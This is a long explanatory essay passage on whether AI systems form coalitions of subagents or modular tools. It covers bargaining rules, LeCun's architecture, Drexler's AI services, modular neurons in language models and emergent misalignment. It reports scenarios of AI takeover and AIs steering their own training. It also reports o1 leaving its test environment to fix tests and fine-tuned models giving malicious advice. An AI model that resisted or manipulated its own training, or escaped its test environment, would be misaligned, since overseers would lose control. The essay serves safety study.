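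Another commenter argued that good bargainers would take every available mutual gain, and that this requires them to build a single maximiser. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves something close to this for two parties who commission a machine to act for both, but shows that the weights it gives their interests can't stay fixed if their beliefs differ. The machine has to judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. After each observation, it also has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to the observation.

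Suppose the robot's thrift and obedience parts begin with equal weights. Thrift gives a cold night a probability of 20%, and obedience gives it 60%. If the night is cold, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so thrift has a quarter of the influence and obedience has three quarters. If it is mild, thrift has two thirds. Using its own probabilities, each part expects to end up with about 58% of the influence, so both welcome the arrangement. This is one form of the bets that Wentworth and Lorell suggested for members with different beliefs. The merger is odd because the robot's exchange rate between money and comfort changes after a cold night even though neither part's goals have changed. A part that kept predicting badly would lose nearly all its influence. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs, which sets aside Ngo's worry about lying.

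### Arrow's theorem and honest reports

A weighted sum needs a common scale for the parts' utilities. An arbitrator could avoid this by asking each part only to rank the options, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule for combining the rankings that meets three conditions makes one part a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows. The conditions are that the rule turns every possible set of the parts' rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group, puts X above Y whenever every part does, and compares X with Y using only the parts' rankings of those two.

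Majority voting ranked the robot's three heating plans in a circle, which illustrates the problem. Rankings don't record how much each part cares, so a rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish a mild preference from a strong one. A coalition that relies on rankings has to give up one of Arrow's conditions, for example by letting its choice between X and Y depend on how its members rank Z.

A procedure that asks the parts how much they care lets them gain by exaggerating. When the robot's obedience part lost a decision by 6 points to 7, it could have won by reporting 8. A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if no member can gain by misreporting what it wants. Ngo's favourite example is two people sharing a cake by having one cut and the other choose.

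The robot's arbitrator could ask each part to name a temperature and then pick the middle one. If thrift names 17 degrees, safety 20 and obedience 22, the arbitrator sets the room to 20. Obedience gains nothing by naming 30, because the middle answer is still 20. This works because temperatures lie along a line and each part likes a temperature less the further it is from its favourite. For choices without that structure, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every voting rule with at least three possible results sometimes rewards a dishonest vote, unless the rule uses chance or always lets the same voter decide.

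Ngo expects subagents to bargain over procedures for making decisions because they can't foresee every decision they will face. For instance, they could put each subagent in charge of a different kind of decision, or vote on some matters and draw lots on others.

### Markets, auctions and votes

A decision procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, even if all its members have them. Ngo proposes giving the procedure beliefs and goals by combining prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for actions and voting for values.

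In a prediction market, the parts trade shares that pay 1 if a claim turns out to be true, and the price serves as the whole system's probability for that claim. Suppose a share in the guest's arrival costs 0.9 because the calendar lists a visit. The part that has read about the cancelled train can profit by selling until the price is close to 0. A part can also profit from inconsistent prices, and its trades remove the inconsistency. But a thrift part might accept a loss on its trades if a false price kept the heating off. Jan Kulveit, who leads a Prague group that studies complex systems of humans and AIs, told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that market models also allow too few kinds of interaction. Side deals between traders would change the results, and parts with little computing power might lose out to the rest.

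Markets work less well for actions. A trader can profit by predicting one step of a plan, but carrying out the plan requires controlling every step. Ngo therefore proposes that subagents bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and collect the reward it earns. A part that bids 5 for a plan that earns 6 gains 1, while a part that overrates it and bids 9 loses 3. The idea comes from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), whose ideal agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that deliver the high rewards they predict. Filan noted that this depends on giving every bidder some money, so that even one that has failed a million times can try again. A household robot doesn't have time for that many attempts. The auction also needs a single definition of reward, and a part that pursues thrift would define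 it differently from one that pursues obedience.

A market can't settle a disagreement over values because no later event reveals which values were right, so Ngo turns to voting. Following Newberry and Ord's model of a moral parliament, Ngo suggests drawing one ballot at random, so that a part with 30% of the votes gets its favourite option 30% of the time. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the rule is random, and the rule also encourages compromise. Suppose thrift and obedience each have half the votes. Each gives its own favourite temperature a value of 1, the other's favourite 0, and 20 degrees 0.7. If they vote for their favourites, each gets 0.5 on average, but if both switch to 20 degrees, each gets 0.7.

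Ngo acknowledges that the same bargaining rewards threats. If obedience threatens to vote for 28 degrees, which thrift values at −1, thrift's average without a deal falls from 0.5 to 0, so thrift will accept a worse compromise. Random ballots make honest voting the best policy only when voters can't make deals.

### Telling a coalition from a single agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as one agent if treating it that way predicts its behaviour. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country would pollute. Each citizen's utility depended on local pollution and on the world total. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by giving each country a single utility function.

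Under median voting, these predictions had 88.6% less error than assuming the changes had no effect. The improvement was 95.0% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves system, in which voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others and so have no reason to exaggerate. But when one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9.3% worse than assuming no effect.

Choosing a citizen at random amounts to drawing a random ballot, so Ngo's mechanism for values did worst at producing a recognisable agent. Compromises might remove much of the randomness, but the simulation didn't let voters bargain. The other two systems reward honesty, as Ngo wants, and under both, a single utility function described each country well. At least in this simple setting, a well-run coalition was hard to distinguish from a single agent.

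One critic of Ngo makes a similar point about the Portuguese man o' war, which looks and behaves like one jellyfish but is a colony of small, specialised organisms. The critic thinks tight coalitions turn into single-purpose machines, and that looser ones are unstable because their members could pick a leader at random. Ngo replies that picking a leader at random would waste most of what the members could gain by bargaining, and that countries that become dictatorships tend to lose out to those that don't.

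Some choices would still distinguish a coalition from a single maximiser. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob an extra crumb if they cancel their coin toss and give all the cakes to Alice. A maximiser with equal weights accepts, because the crumb raises the total. A coalition that cares about fairness refuses, which violates the independence condition. A coalition might also keep old promises, for example by letting thrift set the temperature this winter because obedience set it last winter. A utility function could describe this only if it included whose turn it was.

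Ngo also worked on a formal model of when agents gain by combining. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it likes better. The model combines agents by multiplying their probabilities, with weights as exponents, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose obedience gives 20 degrees 60%, 22 degrees almost 40% and 17 degrees 0.01%, and thrift does the same with 17 and 22 swapped. With equal weights, the combination gives about 98% to 20 degrees and 1% to each extreme. Each part's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, and its expected score rises from −0.67 under its own probabilities to −0.60 under the combination.

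Lee and colleagues prove that two agents with different probabilities can't both gain in this way if there are only two outcomes, and that random ballots never benefit every member, however many outcomes there are. In some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. But the gains depend on the odd assumption that an agent on its own picks outcomes at random according to its probabilities. If thrift could choose 20 degrees every time, it would score −0.51 and do better alone.

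One can split any agent in the model into any number of distinct subagents, so being able to describe a trained network as a coalition is no evidence that it contains those parts. A subagent can also lose from an agreement that benefits the larger agent it belongs to, so an agreement among the robot's main parts could leave a conflict inside one of them.

### Parts that can't negotiate

Ngo assumes that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves, but admits that this is less plausible for lower-level parts. A subagent that amounts to a whole worldview might understand what a vote is, but a simple thrift score cannot bargain any more than a hunger signal can. An arbitrator can still combine such parts, and incentive-compatible rules are still useful because even simple parts can learn to exaggerate.

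Bargaining must also be able to influence how the agent's goals develop. In current networks, training changes the weights without any part's consent. Ngo thinks advanced AIs could gain some control over this process by choosing their training data, by exploring or thinking in ways that affect how training changes them, or by persuading people to alter the training.

Promises between the parts would still need something to make them binding. A later version of an agent could face heavy pressure to break a burdensome commitment made by an earlier, less intelligent version. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. This might persuade a part that expects to need favours later, but a part that expects to stay in control for good would have little reason to care.

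A coalition may also be unnecessary. One commenter pointed out that a single agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to leaving companies out of economics because individuals could sign the same contracts separately. The commenter replied that nobody would conclude that only companies can have agency. The commenter is right that an agent needn't be a coalition. A basic chess engine searches for moves using a fixed scoring function, without any bargaining between its parts. But a coalition gives its members more security. A planner that merely consults the robot's thrift part can stop whenever thrift becomes inconvenient, while a coalition would need that part's agreement or at least have to follow rules it had accepted.

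### When the whole changes its parts

Kulveit uses the term *hierarchical agency* for the way agents can be made of other agents, and thinks the mathematics for describing it is missing. Game theory deals well with agents on the same level, such as two people or two companies. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of combining preferences, describes how members influence the whole but not how the whole influences its members. *Hierarchical Agency* asks for a theory that represents goals and beliefs, treats the whole and its parts as the same kind of object, and can describe conflicts between levels. Kulveit doesn't claim to have such a theory yet.

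In a cult, the members may sincerely want whatever the cult wants, so the group passes any test based on unanimous preferences, even though the members have lost much of their ability to act for themselves. A robot's arbitrator could produce the same result by retraining the thrift part until it liked warm rooms. Kulveit imagines an AI that has one part tracking helpfulness and another tracking harmlessness, and that might help prepare the data for its own further training. Whichever part had more influence over the data could weaken the other, and the finished system would show no sign of disagreement. Kulveit would like a theory of what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts rather than suppress them.

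### What a divided mind would mean for AI takeover

Some people argue that a complex AI would have too much internal conflict to take over the world. Sotala agrees that the problem is real but points out that people and organisations still largely act as if they had unified goals. Some human inconsistency also has social causes, since people can benefit from hiding a belief that others punish and expressing it when it is safe. An AI trained on a single goal might have no such incentive, though a chatbot trained to give everyone acceptable answers might have a strong one.

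Sotala describes an AI that needs nanotechnology for a takeover and gives most of its attention to the subsystem working on it. The subsystem becomes fixated on theoretical details that no longer matter to the plan. If the other subsystems can't change how the AI sets its priorities, the fixation continues. If they can, each has a reason to seize and keep control of those priorities. Sotala therefore thinks the first superintelligent AI would probably fail at something as complex as taking over the world. But AI systems could become far more unified than people, and with many developers trying, Sotala expects one of them to succeed eventually. A commenter added that an AI could be dangerous without maximising anything, as long as it pursued a harmful goal more competently than people could resist it.

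Ngo suggests that a divided mind might be safer if one of its subagents shared human values. That subagent could easily warn people about the others, which could give it influence over them even if it never gave a warning. The threat would work only if people were likely to believe the warning and able to act on it.

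## The view that modules would be tools with no drives of their own

Modules can bargain only if they have goals, but a general intelligence might consist almost entirely of skill modules that have none, like the household robot's speech recogniser. People who expect this disagree about where the goals would come from. Some describe a single system that chooses goals and uses many skills to pursue them. Others describe a collection of AI services, each doing a limited job for whoever requested it, with no central agent.

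### One system that decides

Carruthers describes a simple practical-reasoning module that takes beliefs and desires from other modules and acts on the strongest desire it can satisfy. He points to desert ants as evidence that arrangements like this are very old. An ant uses the angle of the sun, the time of day and its own movements to work out where its nest and a food source are. Its goal may be to carry food home or to go back for more. The same navigation system gives it a direction in either case but doesn't set the goal.

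Apes seem to try out plans in imagination before acting. In one of Carruthers's examples, a low-ranking chimpanzee knows where to find hidden food but expects a dominant chimpanzee to follow her and take it. She walks the other way and starts to dig. The dominant pushes her aside and takes over the digging, and she doubles back to eat the food. On this account, she first imagines walking straight to the food. Her belief modules predict that she will lose it, and her desire modules respond negatively to that prediction. She then imagines digging elsewhere, and the predicted result includes a meal. The simplest way to choose is to add up her reactions to everything she foresees. A more elaborate mechanism could multiply a reaction by the number of items at stake, so that five yams counted for more than two, or give less weight to distant rewards.

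The chimpanzee described so far chooses only between means, but people also ask which goals deserve priority. Carruthers thinks they do this by putting their desires into words. Someone torn between visiting a friend and finishing a report can think "seeing my friend would be good" and "finishing the report would be good". These thoughts have the form of ordinary beliefs, so a stored belief that friends matter more than deadlines can settle the question. But such a belief may not move anyone to act. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with frontal brain damage who made sensible judgements about what to do and then failed to act on them. Carruthers suggests that people have an innate desire to do whatever they judge best, which competes with their other desires. A single strong desire, such as a desire for cake, can outweigh it and lead them to act against their own judgement.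 This explains weakness of will without a rival subagent.

In the model, decisions happen in one place, but motivation comes from many sources. Some modules produce both beliefs and desires. A module for obligations, for example, produces the belief that one owes a favour and a desire to return it. Adding up reactions gives consistent choices only if the reactions stay the same from one rehearsal to the next, and a hungry chimpanzee may react differently from a fed one. Carruthers wanted to show that a modular mind could reason about what to do, which is a weaker claim than saying its choices would be consistent.

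### Many drives in a single number

An engineer could separate skills from motives more sharply. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an architecture with six main modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and short-term memory keeps track of it. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts where they would lead. A cost module then scores the prediction with a single number representing the machine's discomfort. Because all the modules are differentiable, the machine can calculate how a small change in its plan would change the cost. The actor uses this to improve the plan, carries out the first step and starts again. The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task.

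Lower levels of this machine would have only temporary goals, set by the levels above. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. The high-level plan includes mixing the ingredients, which isn't itself a hand movement, so the level below treats it as a condition and plans hand movements that satisfy it. The condition lapses when the batter is smooth. A subagent that builds stairs at the expense of the house goes wrong because its goal doesn't lapse or adjust in this way.

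The cost module consists of a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, compare changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. LeCun says that basic drives belong in the intrinsic cost, and he suggests many candidates. The machine might feel good when it stands up, has a full energy supply, meets something new, interacts with people or perceives joy in someone nearby, and bad when it is near a fire or holding a dangerous tool.

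So LeCun's machine has one motivational module with many drives inside it. With fixed weights on those drives, the machine could still have coherent values. But LeCun also lets the configurator modulate the intrinsic cost "to drive different behavior at different times". Suppose the robot's cost for a temperature is the owner's displeasure plus the gas used, both in points. At 22 degrees, displeasure is 0 and gas is 5, for a total of 5. At 18 degrees, displeasure is 6 and gas is 1, for a total of 7, so the robot chooses 22. If the configurator doubles the weight on gas, the totals become 10 and 8, and the robot chooses 18. That would be reasonable if the price of gas had doubled. If the configurator switched the weight back and forth without such a reason, the robot would keep changing the temperature and undoing its own work, even though it always minimised a single total cost.

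The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the human brain in a similar way. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world and generates thoughts and plans. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives and determines which thoughts are worth pursuing. The steering subsystem can't process a concept like "eating that cake", so other circuits learn to translate it into simpler terms, such as a sweet taste. These circuits play roughly the same role as the critic in LeCun's design.

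Byrnes doubts that putting all the drives in one place would make them harmonious. He objects that LeCun's list combines drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which give a machine reasons to resist human control, with drives meant to make it kind. Such a machine would be "torn", and nothing in the proposal ensures that the kind drives would outweigh the others. People have both kinds of drive, and they sometimes help others and sometimes help themselves at others' expense. This objection is about safety more than coherence, because a machine could always weigh kindness against curiosity in the same way and still treat people badly.

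Byrnes has a further point that does threaten coherence. The steering subsystem evaluates thoughts, and a thought about an option always emphasises some features and leaves out others. Suppose someone has won a prize and can choose between three sets of plates:

- A: five lovely plates
- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- C: five plates of middling quality

The winner may notice that B has more plates than A and choose B. Between B and C, they may notice average quality instead. If a lovely plate scores 10, a middling one 6 and an ugly one 1, C averages 6 and B only (5 × 10 + 10 × 1) / 15 = 4, so they choose C. They then choose A over C because A averages 10. These preferences are circular, even if the winner has only one motivational system and it would always give the same thought the same score.

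Nobody has run this exact experiment, though Byrnes bases it on similar findings. A commenter objected that B is plainly better than C, since the winner could throw the ugly plates away. Byrnes answered that many people wouldn't think of splitting up the set, especially if the good and bad plates came mixed together. They disagree about how common the mistake is, but the mechanism would be real even if only some people made it. A machine that summarises its options before scoring them could make the same mistake.

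Learning can also add to a system's original preferences. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out because he wanted to check Twitter. After enough repetitions, taking out the phone became attractive in itself, and he did it without knowing why. A machine that learned this way could begin with one drive and acquire habits that persisted after they no longer served their purpose.

Byrnes expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences, but fewer of them as they learn. People who notice that they are working at cross-purposes usually try to stop, because they can then satisfy more of their other preferences. That success reinforces the habit of looking for such conflicts. Merging this way requires less than a contract between subagents, since it needs only one learner that can notice a problem. But any contradictions the learner fails to notice will remain.

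### A controller for modules that run in parallel

Skill modules can contradict each other even when no values are at stake. The company Altera ran into this problem in *Project Sid* (2024), which placed groups of ten to more than a thousand AI agents in the video game Minecraft. Each agent had about ten modules running at once, including memory, speech, goal generation and physical skills. Altera describes an agent called Abby with separate language-model modules for talking and acting. When another agent asks her for a pickaxe, the talking module answers "Sure thing!" while the acting module sends her off to explore. The other agent may then try to mine with a pickaxe that doesn't exist.

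Altera calls the missing quality "coherence", meaning that an agent's outputs fit together, not that one utility function describes its preferences. A single call to a language model could produce both the words and the action, but Altera thought this would stop working once an agent also had to control its gaze, its face and each of its limbs. Its solution was to have one module, the Cognitive Controller, make all the high-level decisions. The controller receives information from the other modules through a bottleneck that keeps only what seems relevant. It then broadcasts its decision to the other modules, which strongly shapes what the agent says. If the controller decides that Abby will explore, her talking module should turn the request down.

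The design makes sense, but Altera's experiments don't show how much the controller contributes. Altera compared agents with the full architecture, which collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour, with simpler agents that lacked most of the modules but kept the controller. A real test would remove only the controller and count how often agents said one thing and did another.

Designers can also use the bottleneck to influence an agent's values without adding a drive. Altera notes that designers can make agents more sociable by ensuring that social information always reaches the controller. If a robot's controller always received the gas bill but only sometimes received the owner's complaints, the robot would look thrifty, whatever its official goal. Still, a controller can only coordinate the motives a system has, and *Project Sid* lists the lack of robust innate drives,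 such as survival and curiosity, among its agents' limitations.

### Services with no central agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general intelligence doesn't need a central agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing set of systems that each perform some task, such as translating a document or designing a part. One such task is developing new services. The whole collection could eventually do anything people want done, so it would be generally intelligent, though no single system would need to be.

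Drexler's case depends on bounded tasks, which have limits in space, time and scope. A translator takes in one text and produces another. It may need to know a lot about the world to do this well, but its task doesn't depend on what happens after the translation is finished. Making it better at its task also tends to make it worse at everything else, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Unneeded abilities use money and computation, so developers who take this into account will remove them. The argument fails if a developer sets an open-ended objective, such as making as much money as possible, or ignores resource use and side effects.

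Drexler also argues that the usual conditions for rational preferences place almost no restrictions on such systems, since a program that makes one choice and stops can't violate them. A collection of services might not have a utility function even if every service in it did. One service could propose a plan while another looked for flaws in it, and a customer could consult either of them or a competitor. Services that always give the same output for the same input also can't adapt their behaviour to make deals with each other.

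These arguments show that a collection of services need not become a single agent, but they don't rule it out. Being able to talk to the parts separately is weaker evidence than Drexler suggests, because a customer can also deal separately with a company's sales and legal departments, and List and Pettit still count companies as agents. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into agents of any kind. He adds that the accidental emergence of troublesome agents "must be a real concern", because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems.

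Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take that possibility further in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggesting that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are each less than generally capable. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. An orchestrating agent asks a second agent to find company filings and market news. A third extracts revenue and income from the filings, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the orchestrator combines the results.

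The main reason to expect a patchwork is cost. A business that needs figures from a thousand invoices has little reason to pay for the most capable model if a cheap specialist is good enough. Common standards for communication between agents make it easier to find specialists and pass work between them. Tomašev and colleagues think the shift to a patchwork could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better orchestrator. It could also happen with no orchestrator, if agents bought skills from each other in a market. People could also be part of the patchwork, doing narrow jobs for a network of agents that set the objectives.

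Drexler and the DeepMind researchers agree about how capabilities might combine, but they draw different conclusions about agency. Tomašev and colleagues cite List and Pettit for the idea that a group can have motivational states that its members lack. The financial example doesn't require such states, since its only goal is the one in the customer's request. To detect a patchwork AGI, the researchers would look for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Both signs concern capability, so a network could show both and have no goals except those in its users' requests.

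### How tools become agents

The best-known objection to relying on tools is economic. The writer Holden Karnofsky described "tool AI" using the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving a person to decide whether to follow it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern replies that people want to arrive without driving more than they want directions, so an AI that acts will often be worth more than one that advises.

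Keeping a person in charge of each action also limits speed. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a financial trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. As the software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay and may start to make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, they mainly chose between the computers' suggestions. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

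Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run can learn more efficiently than one that takes whatever it receives. And an agent that has learned when not to act can always behave like a tool, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. One critic replied that training models to predict huge amounts of fixed data is hard to beat as a way of building intelligence, so large models without goals of their own would supply most of an agent's intelligence.

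*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AIs become more "driven" as training makes them more effective, and that companies make them agentic because users want it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. o1 showed initiative, possibly of a dangerous kind, but it was still pursuing the task it had been given. Economic pressure gives companies a strong reason to build systems that act, but much less reason to build systems with drives that last beyond the task, since a customer who wants a hotel booking gains nothing from software that still cares about hotels after the room is booked.

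How people use AI in 2026 fits parts of both positions. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not handle software tasks longer than about three hours. Models working alone or in large teams now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and, as Gwern predicted, people don't approve every step. But much of the work still consists of assigned tasks with an end, as Drexler's proposal requires.

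The agents are much less specialised than Drexler expected. In a 2023 review of his report, he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought that developers could fit general models into narrow roles through training and instructions. This weakens the comparison with buses and race cars. A bus physically can't set a speed record, but a general model working as a translator can also plan a route or write a program. Its training, its instructions and the permissions its operators set keep it in its role. If a team is built from copies of such a model, any unwanted tendency in the model could appear in every copy, whatever its role.

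### Goals that nobody chose

A collection of tools can produce a result that no one wanted. Gwern mentions complaints that navigation apps make traffic worse, and Braess's paradox, a result about road networks, shows how that can happen. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. If the drivers split evenly, each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so everyone arrives in 65. Then someone opens an instant shortcut that lets drivers take both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is less than the wide road's 45. An app that finds the fastest route for each driver will therefore send everyone down both narrow roads, and the trip will take 80 minutes.

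The apps and drivers together have made every journey 15 minutes longer, but they don't have the goal of causing traffic jams. If the city closed the shortcut, journeys would take 65 minutes again, and nothing in the system would look for another way to delay people. A collection behaves more like an agent when it keeps reaching the same result by new means after someone blocks the old ones.

Selection could produce that kind of persistence. For example, an energy company might sell three services for household robots: one forecasts the gas bill, one recommends temperatures and one writes messages to the owner. Every month, the company keeps whichever versions bring in the most revenue. After a year, the forecasts are slightly too low, the recommended temperatures are a degree too high, and the messages are very reassuring. No manager decided to overheat people's homes, and none of the services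 represents that as a goal. But if a regulator then requires accurate forecasts, monthly selection will favour messages that make owners less likely to read them. Drexler calls system-level tendencies of this sort "tropisms", after the way plants turn towards light, and distinguishes them from an agent's will. The distinction matters less to the customers paying for the gas than to anyone predicting what the system will do next, since monthly selection can't foresee the regulator's next move as a planning agent could.

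Checking the services one at a time could miss the problem. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the system they form is safe. Drexler suggests watching which services a larger system calls on. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for help in making nerve poisons should set off an alarm. Such monitoring could catch a system with an unusual plan. It would be less useful against the energy company, whose services make only ordinary requests. An inspector there would have to compare the forecasts with the gas bills.

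## Whether the specialised parts of current models hold separate values that can be read

An inspector can at least see where one of the energy company's services ends and the next begins. The parts of a trained language model aren't marked, so researchers have to look for them by finding out which neurons matter for which tasks. A neuron in these networks is a unit that computes one number, its *activation*, for each token of text.

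### Separate neurons for separate skills

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, searched six models with between 24 and 123 billion weights for the neurons that matter in 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into four domains, each with its own network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

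The direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to change its activation and see how the answer changes, but each of these models has between 1.3 and 2.5 million such neurons. *Attribution patching* estimates the result for all of them at once. It uses pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the gradient, which measures how much the model's leaning towards "are" would change if the activation rose slightly. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and a gradient of 0.5 scores (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Another neuron might respond just as strongly to the plural but score 0, because the choice of verb doesn't depend on it and its gradient is therefore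 0.

Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on either. Overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 shared neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two lists drawn at random would share about two. The domains are therefore distinct, but even arithmetic and social reasoning share far more neurons than chance would produce.

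Attribution patching is an approximation, so the researchers checked it by ablation. They ran the model on one task while replacing the activations of another task's key neurons with the ones those neurons would have had on the altered prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. Language was the most separate domain. Disabling its neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. In one demonstration, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when its language neurons were disabled, and it wrote good English but drew the wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were disabled.

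The separation is weaker in some places than these averages suggest. Disabling social-reasoning neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on social tasks and 2.0 on others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It also depends on how many neurons count as important. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap within a domain was only 1.4 times the overlap across domains. In the one model where the researchers tried disabling that many, accuracy fell by 43 points within a domain and by nearly 17 elsewhere. So each domain seems to have a core of specialised neurons and a wider set that serves several domains, which fits the loose sense of "module" much better than Fodor's.

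One possible explanation is that tasks in the same domain use similar words. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights. It scored 77% on the language tasks but between 3% and 9% on the three kinds of reasoning. Guessing would score 25% on the reasoning tasks, and GPT-2 did worse mostly because it gave the same answer to both versions of a question. It separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another, even though it can represent the meanings of words about people and objects. The finer divisions therefore seem to appear only in models that can do the tasks. With only one weak model for comparison, it's hard to tell whether they depend on that ability or on something else that came with size and better training.

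Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. Predicting the last page of a detective novel may require logic to rule out suspects, social reasoning to identify a motive, and physics to work out the path of a bullet, all at the same time. If the same neurons represented all of this, the signals could get mixed up, and an update that improved the model's arithmetic might damage its grammar. Interference could explain why a network trained all at once would have specialised parts, which the argument from design couldn't. The explanation also doesn't depend on biology. Brains save energy by keeping most neurons quiet, but nothing in a language model's training penalises it for using many neurons. It remains a hypothesis, since the study didn't vary the amount of interference to see whether specialisation changed.

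The divisions don't always follow the everyday names of skills. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could easily have been separate: *theory of mind* (working out what other people believe, want and feel) and *pragmatics* (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony). Across 48 models, those that did better at one tended to do better at the other (correlation 0.68). In 20 of the models, the researchers then looked for units that responded differently to stories about minds and to similar stories without them. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a comparison story, a printed bus timetable is out of date.

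Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics somewhat more than zeroing the same number of the least responsive units did. But it didn't harm pragmatics reliably more than general language ability, and it also made the models worse at tracking which object was where. Oddly, the units that the researchers found using stories about what speakers intend, the closest match to pragmatics, didn't show the predicted pattern. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Their evidence is compatible with the four domains that Han and colleagues found, because Han and colleagues' language tasks tested grammar and word meanings, not irony.

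### Knowing what is wrong

All of this concerns skill modules. A part that tracks who believes what is equally useful for comforting a guest and deceiving one. Specialisation alone doesn't give a part a will of its own, as Pietraszewski and Wertz argued about people.

Two of the social tasks that Han and colleagues used seem to test values. In one, the model reads that Ali let a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake and has to continue with "moral" or "immoral". In the other, it judges whether opening a sibling's package is appropriate. Models that pass these tests know what people consider right and wrong, but they may not act on that knowledge, just as a con artist may not. If engineers disabled the neurons behind these answers in the household robot, it might describe a theft as proper without starting to steal, and it might also steal with those neurons intact.

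To find a motivational module, researchers would need the opposite result, in which changing one part of a model alters what it tries to bring about but leaves its understanding intact. Experiments on *fine-tuning*, which means giving a trained model a little further training on a smaller set of examples, come closer to this. They still rely mostly on models' written answers to questions, but researchers ask for advice and plans instead of moral verdicts.

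### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) and found that training on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, also produced it. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

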